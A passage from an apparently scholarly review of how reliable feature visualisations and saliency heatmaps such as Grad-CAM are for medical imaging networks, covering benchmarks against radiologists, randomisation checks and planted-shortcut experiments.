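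The best part of the experiment is the comparison between the two lesion networks, a control that few studies of feature maps match. The two networks shared a design and a source of brain slices and differed mainly in the lesions, so the squares in one set of images and the circles in the other must come largely from what the networks had learned.

Even these images show only that squareness matters to the network, not whether any channel detects a whole square. If the convolutions move one pixel at a time, as is usual, each cell in the fifth layer depends on a patch 21 pixels wide. A channel that responded only to right-angled corners would also fill an image with rectangles, because rectangles pack in corners efficiently. The rectangles would vary in size, as these did, because the distance between corners would not affect the channel's response.

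### When nobody knows the answer

In the lesion experiment, the feature was small, had a fixed shape and was enough to decide the label. The researchers had drawn it themselves, so they knew what to look for. The result shows that the method can reveal a feature under these conditions. It doesn't show how often a clear shape appears in a synthesised image when the network relies on something else, which a reader needs to know to interpret an unfamiliar one.

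Suppose an image synthesised to excite a channel in a network trained to detect multiple sclerosis is full of soft round spots. The spots might be lesions, but they might also be blood vessels in cross-section or a finer texture that smoothing has blurred into blobs. Eitel and colleagues could rule out the last two explanations because they knew that the round lesions were there. To check a clinical network, a researcher could train a second copy on the same scans with the diagnoses shuffled. If the second network's images had the same round spots, the spots would not be evidence that the first had learned anything about the disease.

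An ambiguous image is also hard to interpret. Eitel and colleagues suggest that the sex network had too little data for a harder task. It had about 1,190 scans for training, while each lesion network had 81,135 slices. The network's design is another possible explanation. With the same layers in 3D, a fifth-layer cell depends on a block 21 voxels wide, in a scan at least 182 voxels wide. If women's and men's brains differ in many slight ways across the whole brain, the final layers would have to combine those differences, and no image of a single channel could show the combination.

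Carloni's experiments with chest X-rays suggest that lack of data is not the whole explanation. He trained VGG16, a standard network, on 86,524 images from ChestX-ray14, once to separate X-rays with any finding from those with none and once to tell male patients from female. For each task, he first kept the ImageNet weights and trained only the last layer, then retrained the whole network. Accuracy rose from 66.76 to 68.98 per cent for findings and from 79.79 to 95.81 per cent for sex, but in both tasks the synthesised images for the network's outputs became more abstract and harder to interpret.

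So the pictures for sex were still unreadable, even with over 70 times as many training images as the brain network had. The two studies also differ in other ways, since Carloni's images were for final outputs and Eitel and colleagues' were for channels. But his result also casts doubt on their further proposal that data scientists could use such images to check whether a model is suitable for clinical practice. Judged by the clarity of its images, Carloni's 80 per cent network would look better than his 96 per cent one. Its images may have been clearer only because all the features in its convolutional layers were still those learned from everyday photographs.

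Carloni had more success with photographs. The images for "hammer" and "screw" contained fingers and hands, and the image for "llama" contained a wire fence, so each class seemed to include something that often appeared beside the object. Anyone can see that a hand is not part of a hammer, but he argues that chest X-rays are harder to interpret because the image must be legible and the reader needs specialist knowledge to separate the disease from whatever accompanies it.

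He then tried penalties designed for X-rays. These favoured left-right symmetry, a typical spread of brightness, the grain that X-ray detectors produce, and the same mixture of fine and coarse detail as the average of the training images. He found them hard to balance, and the results were generally no easier to interpret. Even if they had worked, the penalty on asymmetry would have tended to remove findings that affect one lung, such as pneumothorax and many pneumonias, or copy them to the other side. The more closely a penalty describes a chest, the more of the image's resemblance to a chest comes from the penalty rather than the network.

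### Do synthesised images take the same path as photographs?

Researchers use synthesised images to explain how a network handles real ones, which requires the network to process both in similar ways. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds in Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), an ordinary ImageNet network. They chose ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each, using the method of Olah and colleagues to excite the output unit for that class. They used output units because the class each one is supposed to detect is known.

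For every layer, they compared the activations from a synthesised image with those from photographs of the same class, using Spearman's correlation, which is high when the same activations rank near the top for both images. They then rescaled the scores so that 1 is the correlation between photographs of the same class, the best a synthesised image could be expected to reach, and 0 is the correlation between photographs of different classes, the result expected for unrelated images. For example, if same-class photographs correlate at 0.40 in some layer, different-class photographs at 0.30, and synthesised images with photographs at 0.31, the rescaled score is 0.1.

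The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. There, the network processed a synthesised image and photographs of the same class about as differently as it processed photographs of unrelated things. The similarity rose in the last third, which is to be expected because the software had optimised each image for a unit at the very end of the network.

Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a synthesised image can convey a cat without having the colours and edges of a photograph. But the difference continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects, where a synthesised image of a cat should activate much the same channels as a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthesised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

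They also tested whether any unfamiliar image would give this result by repeating the comparison with two other collections, one of new photographs of the ImageNet classes and one of photographs of objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed photographs of the same class in these collections much more similarly than it processed synthesised images and photographs. An ordinary change of subject or source therefore can't explain the gap, although synthesised images may be far less familiar to the network than these photographs.

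The layout of the images may account for part of the gap. The researchers correlated whole layers, the largest of which has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position. Photographs often have their subject near the middle, while synthesised images tend to repeat a pattern across the frame. Two images could therefore activate the same channels in different places and have a low correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the gap remains.

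The experiment covered one network and one way of making the images, so its scores can't be assumed to hold for medical images. Neither Eitel and colleagues nor Carloni reports such a comparison for their networks. The comparison may also be harder to make with scans. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers in which the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, because dividing by such a small difference gives unstable scores. Chest X-rays of healthy and sick people look much more alike than photographs of cats and aeroplanes, so more layers might have to be left out.

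A good score would not prove that an image is correct either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a collection of images where all the cows stand on grass. A realistic image of a cow in a field would pass the check, even though the unit does not respond to cows.

### What the highest point leaves out

A better algorithm might make images that the network processes more like real ones. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that there is a limit to what any method based on the highest activation can guarantee. They assume an ideal method that finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activation and reports both values exactly. They then consider how well someone with this information could predict the activation for any other input.

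Always guessing halfway between the highest and lowest values gives an error of at most half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every channel there is another possible channel with the same highest and lowest points for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. By a related theorem, the reader can't even be sure whether the activation for a new input is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

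For example, suppose an image has a single pixel whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. Two channels, A and B, both have their lowest activation, 0, at a brightness of 0.2 and their highest, 1, at 0.8. Channel A stays near 0 except for a narrow peak at 0.8, while channel B stays near 1 except for a narrow dip at 0.2.

| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
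| Activation of B | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

Activation maximisation produces a pixel of brightness 0.8 for both channels, and minimisation produces a pixel of brightness 0.2 for both. Yet at brightness 0.5, one channel is almost inactive and the other almost fully active. From these images alone, guessing an activation of 0.5 at that brightness is wrong by 0.49 for both channels, and any guess that is closer for one is further off for the other.

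In a chest X-ray network, one channel could respond only to pneumothorax while another is active on nearly every X-ray. If the same image activates both most strongly, their synthesised images will be identical, and both channels will appear to detect pneumothorax.

The functions in the proof are just as simple. Each has two flat stretches joined by a ramp, a shape that a neural network with ReLU can reproduce exactly. The result still holds if the reader knows that the activation only rises, or only falls, as the input increases. The highest and lowest points are always enough only under much stronger assumptions, such as that the activation is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. Knowing that the activation can't change steeply may also help. Geirhos and colleagues note that the argument can be extended to the real images that activate a channel most, so it also applies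 to the top patches that experts see when they name a channel.

This result shows that misleading cases are possible for every kind of network it covers, but not how often they arise in practice. Geirhos and colleagues say that answering that would take a much better understanding of which networks training tends to produce. They see no conflict with experiments in which people used synthesised images to predict activations better than chance, since a reader's guesses may happen to suit a particular channel, though the reader can't tell from the image whether they do.

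Other evidence can often tell such channels apart. In a histogram of activations from a random sample of scans, channel A would be quiet on nearly every scan and channel B active on nearly every scan. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use synthesised images for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other methods, including real examples. They also warn anyone auditing a model built by someone else that a network can be altered to change these images while barely affecting its accuracy.

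### Newer methods and whether they work on scans

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the synthesised image until each channel's activations, in several layers, are distributed much as they are for a set of real reference images, instead of seeking the highest activation. On the real images, a channel might, for instance, have many activations near zero and a few large ones. An image that repeats one pattern everywhere produces too many large activations, so the method discourages such repetition. For channels inside the network, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, so that grass behind a bird counts for less than the beak.

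The VITAL paper compares its images with those from MACO and from the method of Olah and colleagues by running them back through ResNet-50. The network assigned VITAL's images to the intended class 99.9 per cent of the time, MACO's 29 per cent and the Olah method's 21 per cent. The two lower rates are surprising, because both methods set out to maximise the score for the intended class. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognised 67 per cent of VITAL's images, 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs.

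These results show that the images are recognisable, but not that they are faithful to the network. VITAL copies statistics from real images of the class, so some of the realism comes from those images. If every reference X-ray for pneumothorax included a chest tube, matching the activations could add a tube to the synthesised image even if the network's decision didn't depend on it. Weighting by relevance should reduce this effect to the extent that the relevance estimates are correct. The processing-path check would also be less independent here, because VITAL is designed to make activations in intermediate layers resemble those of real images. Görgün and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and mention medicine only as a future application.

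Vis-Lens, the method in Zhao and Wang's *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026), uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that produces realistic pictures. It starts from a real photograph, changes a compressed description of it in a direction associated with higher or lower activation, and generates a new picture from the result. Zhao and Wang tested it on units of a network, using ImageNet pictures, and on functional MRI recordings of people's brain responses to photographs. For seven brain regions, Vis-Lens images were more realistic than those from an earlier method and lowered the predicted response further in every region. They raised it more in only three regions, and less in another three. The functional MRI experiment has no bearing on networks that read scans for disease, because its scans measure how a brain responds to pictures.

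With an image generator, a feature in the picture may also come from the generator and not from the network under study. Görgün and colleagues raise this objection to generative methods in general. The risk would be considerable in radiology, because a generator trained on chest X-rays would produce convincing ribs, vessels and perhaps lesions around almost any signal, and a radiologist could not tell from the image which parts were due to the channel.

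The closest medical tests use microscope images. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN on more than 100,000 images of nerve cells grown from people with inherited Parkinson's disease and from healthy controls. They split its activations into sparse features and synthesised images for some of them. They report that the synthesised images matched recognisable structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. As in the lesion experiment, the researchers had a good idea of what might appear, because they had stained the nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes with separate dyes and given the network one input channel for each.

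Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, studied stained tissue using a transformer rather than a CNN. They synthesised an image for each of nine tissue types in bowel cancer slides, and four pathologists labelled these and real samples without being limited to a yes or no. Agreement between the pathologists was 0.75 for real tissue and 0.31 for synthesised images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could still recognise fat and lymphocytes, but often confused connective tissue with smooth muscle, which looks similar under the microscope. Images for individual types of cancer were even harder to recognise. Gustav and colleagues describe the images as exploratory summaries of learned patterns, not causal explanations of the network's decisions.

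No one has yet tried VITAL or Vis-Lens on a network that diagnoses disease from X-rays, CT or MRI. Eitel and colleagues' artificial lesions would be a good first test, because the networks are small and the correct answer is known. A harder test would add a second mark that appears equally often in both classes, and a faithful method should leave it out of the synthesised image.

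## Class heatmaps and how they fare against radiologists and basic checks

A synthesised image describes a channel or an output in general, without reference to any patient. To explain the diagnosis of a single scan, researchers usually publish a class heatmap, often made with Grad-CAM. Of the 127 studies of mouth photographs in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026), 47 used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

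### How the software builds the map

The older method, CAM (class activation mapping), works for networks that end as DenseNet-121 does, by averaging each of the last feature maps and adding up the averages with weights. Suppose each map has *H* × *W* cells, and *A*ₖ(*u*,*v*) is the activation of channel *k* in row *u* and column *v*. The channel's average is

*F*ₖ = (1/*HW*) Σ *A*ₖ(*u*,*v*)

and the score for one diagnosis is

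*z* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ*F*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the channel's weight for that diagnosis and *b*, the bias, is a constant that is the same for every scan. CAM applies the same weights to the maps themselves, before any averaging:

*M*(*u*,*v*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*,*v*)

Adding up *M* over all its cells gives *HW* times the weighted sum of the averages, so

Σ *M*(*u*,*v*) = *HW*(*z* − *b*)

The average of the heatmap is therefore exactly the score minus the bias.

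Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other endings by taking its weights from gradients. The gradient ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*,*v*) is the rate at which the score rises as one activation rises. Grad-CAM averages this over the cells of each map, uses the average as the channel's weight, and keeps only the positive part of the result:

*α*ₖ = (1/*HW*) Σ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*,*v*)

*G*(*u*,*v*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*,*v*))

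In a network that ends with averaging and a weighted sum, raising an activation in any cell by 1 raises the channel's average by 1/*HW* and the score by *w*ₖ/*HW*. So *α*ₖ is *w*ₖ/*HW*, and Grad-CAM is the CAM map divided by *HW*, with negative values set to zero. The division has no visible effect once the software has rescaled the colours. Chapagai and colleagues checked the equivalence on eight chest X-rays and found that, after allowing for the division, the two calculations differed by at most 0.0000153 on maps that peaked at 31.25.

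The equivalence fails for networks such as VGG16, whose fully connected layers can weight a channel differently in different places. If activity in one channel raises the score at the top of the lung and lowers it equally at the base, the channel's gradients can average to zero. Grad-CAM then leaves the channel out of the heatmap, even though it may have determined the diagnosis.

### A two-by-two example

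For example, suppose a network has two channels whose maps have 2 × 2 cells. The first map has a 4 at top left, the second has a 2 at bottom right, and every other cell is zero. The weights are 1 and −1, so the second channel counts against the diagnosis. The channel averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score minus the bias is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The CAM has 4 at top left, −2 at bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Its sum is 2, which is the number of cells (4) times 0.5, consistent with the formula.

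Grad-CAM divides by four and removes the negative cell. The evidence against the diagnosis was half as strong as the evidence for it, and it has left no trace in the picture. The second row below shows what happens if that evidence gets stronger:

| Peak of the second channel | Score minus bias | CAM, top left and bottom right | Grad-CAM, top left and bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 and −2 | 1 and 0 |
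| 6 | −0.5 | 4 and −6 | 1 and 0 |

The score has dropped by a full point, but the Grad-CAM heatmap is the same. The heatmap doesn't show the bias either. If the bias is −3, as it might be for a rare disease, the score in the first row is −2.5, a probability of about 8 per cent. Software that scales each heatmap to its own maximum will still colour the top left corner bright red.

For networks of this kind, the heatmap breaks the score down by location. A high score for pneumonia and a strong heatmap over the lung are the same evidence, so the heatmap can't confirm the score. The location is new information, since moving the 4 to another corner would change the map but not the score. A heatmap centred on a letter marker can therefore reveal that a network is relying on the marker, but one centred on the lung is much less informative. Chapagai and colleagues found that wrong positive predictions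 usually had heatmaps as anatomically plausible as those of correct ones.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Researchers can test the location a heatmap highlights if someone has marked the disease on the scans. Arun, Gaw and colleagues did this for eight kinds of attribution map in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), and added three tests of robustness. Their 2020 preprint gives the detailed results. They fine-tuned Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 on two public collections: 10,675 X-rays with outlines of pneumothorax and 14,863 X-rays with boxes around pneumonia. The networks classified well, with AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.936.

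Apart from Grad-CAM, most of the methods trace the score back to individual pixels. The plain gradient measures how the score responds to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages these maps over noisy copies of the scan. Integrated gradients, which Khakzar and colleagues applied to activations, is applied here to pixels, and smooth integrated gradients combines it with SmoothGrad. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it moves back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM combines the result with the Grad-CAM map. XRAI divides the scan into small regions and ranks them using integrated gradients.

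AUROC tends to overstate how well a heatmap locates a lesion, because lesions usually cover few pixels. Suppose a lesion covers 100 of a scan's 10,000 pixels, and the heatmap's 1,000 brightest pixels include 80 of them. The highlighted area then covers 80 per cent of the lesion and only 9 per cent of the healthy pixels, so the AUROC will be high, even though only 8 per cent of the highlighted area is lesion. Arun and colleagues therefore relied mainly on AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of the highlighted area that is lesion) against recall (the share of the lesion that is highlighted) at every brightness threshold. A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the lesion's share of the image, which is 0.01 in this example.

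They compared each method with two baselines. One was a network trained to locate the disease, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. The other was the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation scans, an image that is the same for every patient.

For pneumothorax, the scores ranged from 0.024 for smooth integrated gradients to 0.224 for XRAI. The average outline scored 0.142, and Grad-CAM was statistically indistinguishable from it. The U-Net scored 0.404, so the task was hard even for a network that had learned from outlines. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519, the average box 0.465 and the RetinaNet 0.596. Grad-CAM came second among the eight methods but did worse than the average box. The AUROC figures for the same comparison put Grad-CAM behind the fixed picture on both diseases:

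| AUROC for separating diseased pixels from the rest | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| XRAI | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Average outline or box | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.874 | 0.947 |

The average outline of pneumothorax, which can be drawn without a classifier, showed its position in a given patient at least as well as that patient's Grad-CAM heatmap. Part of the reason may be that the last layers of both networks had 10 × 10 cells, a grid too coarse to follow a thin rim of air along the chest wall. Arun and colleagues suggest that this coarseness is why Grad-CAM did relatively better with boxes, which have simple shapes.

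A low score can mean that Grad-CAM misrepresents the network or that the network itself is poor, and the overlap alone isn't enough to tell which. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube indicates pneumothorax and lies mostly outside the outline. If the network relied on the tube, a heatmap centred on the tube would represent the network correctly but score badly for location.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of work on tissue slides, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish "causal validity" (whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction) from "causability" (whether the explanation makes medical sense to an expert). An explanation can have either without the other. Testing causal validity means covering the region and running the network again, but they warn that a blank patch is unlike any tissue and can distort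 the result.

Arun and colleagues tested robustness by comparing the heatmaps that different networks produced for the same X-ray. They tested repeatability with two separately trained Inception-v3 networks, and reproducibility with an Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121. They scored similarity with the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, and took 0.5 as the minimum. Grad-CAM failed both tests for pneumothorax but passed both for pneumonia. XRAI was the most stable method, with a repeatability of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia.

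Failing these tests is less serious than failing to locate the disease, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence, in which case their heatmaps should differ. The comparison also favours the U-Net, which scored 0.976 for repeatability on pneumothorax, because two mostly black masks will resemble each other wherever their few bright pixels lie. Still, a hospital that retrains its network should expect some patients to get the same diagnosis with a different heatmap.

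### Comparisons with radiologists

Trained localisation networks set a high standard for comparison, and radiologists don't agree perfectly with one another, so several groups have measured heatmaps against human performance. The best-known comparison, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta and published in 2022, tested seven methods on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM did better than the other six, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

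The team suspected that enlarging the heatmaps to match the X-rays partly explained their poor performance. The Decoder's *clinical ai widespread method performs poorly in benchmark* says the heatmaps were 14 × 14 cells and the X-rays typically 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. Each cell therefore covers about 143 pixels in each direction, too coarse to outline a small nodule. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

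Matching a finding's outline is hard for a heatmap as coarse as Grad-CAM's, but Grad-CAM also does poorly on the easier test of placing its brightest point inside the finding. On 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford, the brightest point fell inside the finding 57.5 per cent of the time with Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121, compared with 88.8 per cent for radiologists who marked one point each.

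*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) repeated most of Arun and colleagues' tests on X-rays of the arm and hand. Three specialist radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities, which included fractures, arthritis and metal implants. The AUPRC for location ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, while the radiologists averaged 0.816. The radiologists' average is probably inflated. The reference was the consensus of three readers, and if the same three supplied the human scores, each was scored against a reference they had helped to set.

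The gap was much smaller for repeatability. Maps from separately trained networks overlapped with an IoU of 0.427 to 0.551, depending on the method, compared with 0.613 for the radiologists. So the radiologists who defined the correct regions disagreed about their extent nearly as much as two networks did. With a different network design, the IoU fell to between 0.250 and 0.502.

The choice of measure affected the conclusion. In a 2022 conference abstract, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, Venkatesh and colleagues reported localisation AUROCs from 0.755 for Grad-CAM to 0.863 for XRAI and called them reasonable. Two years later, they used AUPRC and a comparison with humans, and judged all six methods inferior.

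Eye doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, the visible head of the optic nerve, where the disease enlarges a central hollow called the cup. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks, five of each of four designs, on photographs of this area and applied nine attribution methods. They divided the image into sectors and estimated how often each sector was the most relevant to a network's decisions, rather than scoring the maps one at a time.

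The background and the sectors towards the nose and the temple were particularly influential, which agrees poorly with medical criteria. No region dominated, since even these three were the most relevant only 14.55 to 28.16 per cent of the time on average. Maps from networks with the same architecture agreed to some extent, and maps from different architectures agreed much less. Every architecture had learned from the same sets of images, so the architecture itself must affect which region the map highlights. A doctor comparing two products might attribute a difference between their maps to the disease when it came from the architecture.

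### What the randomisation test can prove

Untrained networks can produce feature maps that follow the anatomy, and the same may be true of attribution maps. The randomisation test, which Julius Adebayo and others introduced in 2018, is meant to detect this. Arun and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception-v3 with random numbers, block by block from the last layer to the first, then made the maps again and measured how similar they were to the originals.

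They also needed a rule for how much change is enough. For each method, they took 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network and used their average similarity as the threshold. A method passes if randomising the whole network changes its map for an X-ray more than switching to a different X-ray would. The results for four of the eight methods were:

| Method | Pneumothorax: similarity / threshold | Pneumonia: similarity / threshold |
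|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 / 0.435, pass | 0.369 / 0.542, pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 / 0.359, pass | 0.234 / 0.299, pass |
| Plain gradient | 0.250 / 0.239, fail | 0.173 / 0.200, pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 / 0.631, fail | 0.723 / 0.646, fail |

Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed for both, but by only 0.005 for pneumothorax. If the reported spread of 0.106 is a standard deviation, the standard error of an average over 50 pairs is about 0.015, three times that margin, so Grad-CAM could have failed on a different sample of pairs.

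Results also differ between studies. In Venkatesh and colleagues' conference abstract, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and smooth integrated gradients passed, and Grad-CAM did not. In their 2024 article, every method passed except smooth integrated gradients. Four of the six verdicts reversed, although both studies tested the same methods on X-rays from the same source. XRAI, which failed twice in Arun and colleagues' tests, passed in the 2024 article. Whether a method passes evidently depends on the network, data, similarity measure and threshold as well as the method.

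Grad-CAM can pass the randomisation check simply because it calculates its map from the weights being changed. In the two-by-two example, replacing the weights 1 and −1 with −1 and 1 moves the bright cell from the top left corner to the bottom right. The new map has nothing in common with the old one, but this does not show whether the old one was right. Chapagai and colleagues' heatmaps passed for the same reason when the researchers randomised the scoring layer. A method that used the network's weights to generate meaningless noise would also pass easily, because any change in the weights would produce different noise.

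Guided backpropagation, a more realistic example, passed for both diseases, but only once the last block had been randomised. At every earlier stage it stayed above the threshold. Arun and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that this method partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the network's prediction. They also mention a study in which eye specialists rated its maps highly, perhaps because a partial copy of the scan looks precise.

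Failing the check is stronger evidence than passing it, but a failure also needs careful interpretation. XRAI takes the outlines of its regions from the scan, so its maps keep much of their structure when the network is random. But maps from the trained network located both diseases significantly better than maps from the random one. Training had affected which regions XRAI chose, though this mostly didn't show in the similarity index. A correct map can also fail. If the strongest feature in an image is a metal clip, a trained network may rely on it and a random network may also respond to it, so both maps should centre on the clip.

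Comparing how well the two networks' maps locate the disease seems more useful than checking whether the maps look different. With Grad-CAM, the trained network's heatmaps located both diseases better than the random network's. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation showed no difference between the networks for pneumonia. SmoothGrad and smooth integrated gradients located pneumonia better in the random network, which had not been trained to detect it.

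### When the output changes and the heatmap doesn't

A network used in a hospital may well receive images that differ slightly from those it was trained on. A useful heatmap should then change if, and only if, the network's output changes. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* by making small alterations to images, using 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. Their measure, the prediction–saliency correlation, is high when changes in the heatmap correspond closely to changes in the output. On the chest X-rays, the highest scores among seven methods were 0.25 for sensitivity (whether heatmaps change when they should) and 0.12 for robustness (whether they stay the same when they should).

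They also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without knowing how it worked. They altered the X-rays so that its AUROC fell by 8.6 per cent while its heatmaps stayed the same. A doctor who used the heatmaps to judge whether the prototype was working normally would have had no warning of the drop.

Closer inspection of the X-rays would not have helped much. Two radiologists examined 270 pairs of images and correctly identified the altered ones in fewer than 44.8 per cent of attempts. If the task was to pick the altered image from each pair, that is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

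The two-by-two example shows how easily this can happen with Grad-CAM, because extra evidence against a diagnosis lowers the score but never appears in the heatmap. The prototype may have failed in some other way. Zhang and colleagues also searched for alterations that would stop the heatmap from matching the output, whereas ordinary scanner noise isn't selected for that effect. Their result shows that a diagnosis can get worse while the heatmap stays the same, but not how often this would happen by accident in a hospital.

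### Current practice

Five years after Arun and colleagues' article, researchers in many medical papers still judge heatmaps by eye, though some now report numbers. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. They found that 95 per cent corresponded at least partly to the expected region, and noted visible attention to artefacts in 9 per cent. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review can't show whether heatmaps for wrong predictions, where they are most needed, would have looked any less plausible.

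Agreement between methods has also been offered as evidence of what a network has learned. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* (2026) compared Grad-CAM, a variant called Grad-CAM++, and occlusion maps, which record how the output changes as the software covers each part of the image. All three highlighted the same anatomical regions, and the paper took this to confirm that the network had learned real signs of fracture and not shortcuts. Occlusion maps test directly whether a region affects the output, but they don't show whether the network is responding to the fracture or to something else in that region. If the network recognised fractures by the plaster cast, covering the cast would lower the score, and all three maps would highlight the cast, which lies where a doctor expects the fracture to be.

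Other researchers have been more careful. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* (2026) drew boxes around the most active regions of limb X-rays and acknowledged that, lacking expert annotations, it could not measure whether the boxes were in the right place. Hsu and Yu (2026), in *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, compared attribution maps with expert outlines of brain tumours and stated that the comparison did not in itself indicate any diagnostic capability. Their caution is justified because some overlap between the maps and the outlines was to be expected, as it was for the tumour networks that Natekar and colleagues dissected.

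Proposals to replace Grad-CAM often rest on a few attractive examples. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) compares methods by eye on brain tumours. ScoreCAM looked among the best, although it marked three tumour regions in a scan that had two. *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) trains a small network on each image to find the smallest part that preserves the classifier's activations and diagnosis. On skin photographs, the resulting masks follow the lesion far more sharply than Grad-CAM, and the classifier's average confidence rose from 75 to 93 per cent when it saw only the masked image.

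The rise in confidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training rewarded masks for producing the same diagnosis with high probability. A high probability therefore mainly shows that the training worked. The rise also shows that the classifier did not treat the masked image as equivalent to the original, so it is harder to claim that the mask reveals the basis of the original decision. Suhail and colleagues compared the two methods on selected skin images and gave no score for the masks over a whole test set.

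*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of lesions on 912 CT images and reports a mean IoU of 0.72, equivalent to two regions of equal size sharing 84 per cent of their area. The heatmap's brightest point fell inside the lesion in 91 per cent of cases. Both figures are far better than the chest X-ray studies would suggest, possibly because ribs and organs do not overlap in a CT slice as they do in an X-ray.

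The researchers counted only three to five lesions as missed or insufficiently highlighted, yet a rate of 91 per cent implies that the brightest point lay outside the lesion in about 82 of the 912 images. The smaller number may reflect a more lenient judgement, in which a heatmap counts as adequate if it covers the lesion at all. It would also help to know how well the average of the lesion outlines scores on the same images, since most lesions may have been near the centre, as they were in the prostate study.

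## Experiments with planted shortcuts and edited scans

When a heatmap misses the lesion, comparing it with a radiologist's outline can't show whether the heatmap is wrong about the network. Researchers can test this by planting a shortcut. They add a mark, such as a hospital tag, to the training scans of one class, so that the mark alone predicts the label. If adding the same mark in a known place on a new scan changes the trained network's answer, the mark is one thing the network relies on, and an accurate heatmap should highlight it. Eitel and colleagues used artificial brain lesions for the same purpose in synthesised images.

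### A tag, stripes and blur in hand and knee X-rays

*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used this design to test whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. The networks sorted hand X-rays into five age groups (12,282 training images), graded arthritis in knee X-rays (5,778 training images) and identified dog breeds in photographs. In separate versions of the data, the researchers gave one class, which was pre-puberty in the hand X-rays, a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

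To verify that a network relied on the mark, they added it to unmarked images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the network switched to the marked class. They called it a shortcut network if it switched on more than 85% of these images, and a normal network if it switched on less than 10% for every class and all three marks. They left out networks between these limits, so the results apply to clear-cut cases.

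They then made attribution maps with four methods and compared them using the structural similarity index. The measure for a known shortcut compares a shortcut network's map of a marked scan with the correct map, which is bright only over the mark. The measure for an unknown shortcut compares maps of clean scans from a shortcut network and a normal network. High similarity is bad here, because someone with only clean scans would see nothing unusual. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of marked scans. High similarity is again bad, because the normal network ignores the mark and its map should look different. A variant of this measure compares the normal network's map with the correct map for the shortcut network.

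The results for the tag in hand X-rays were:

| Measure | Better if | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut known | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut unknown | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
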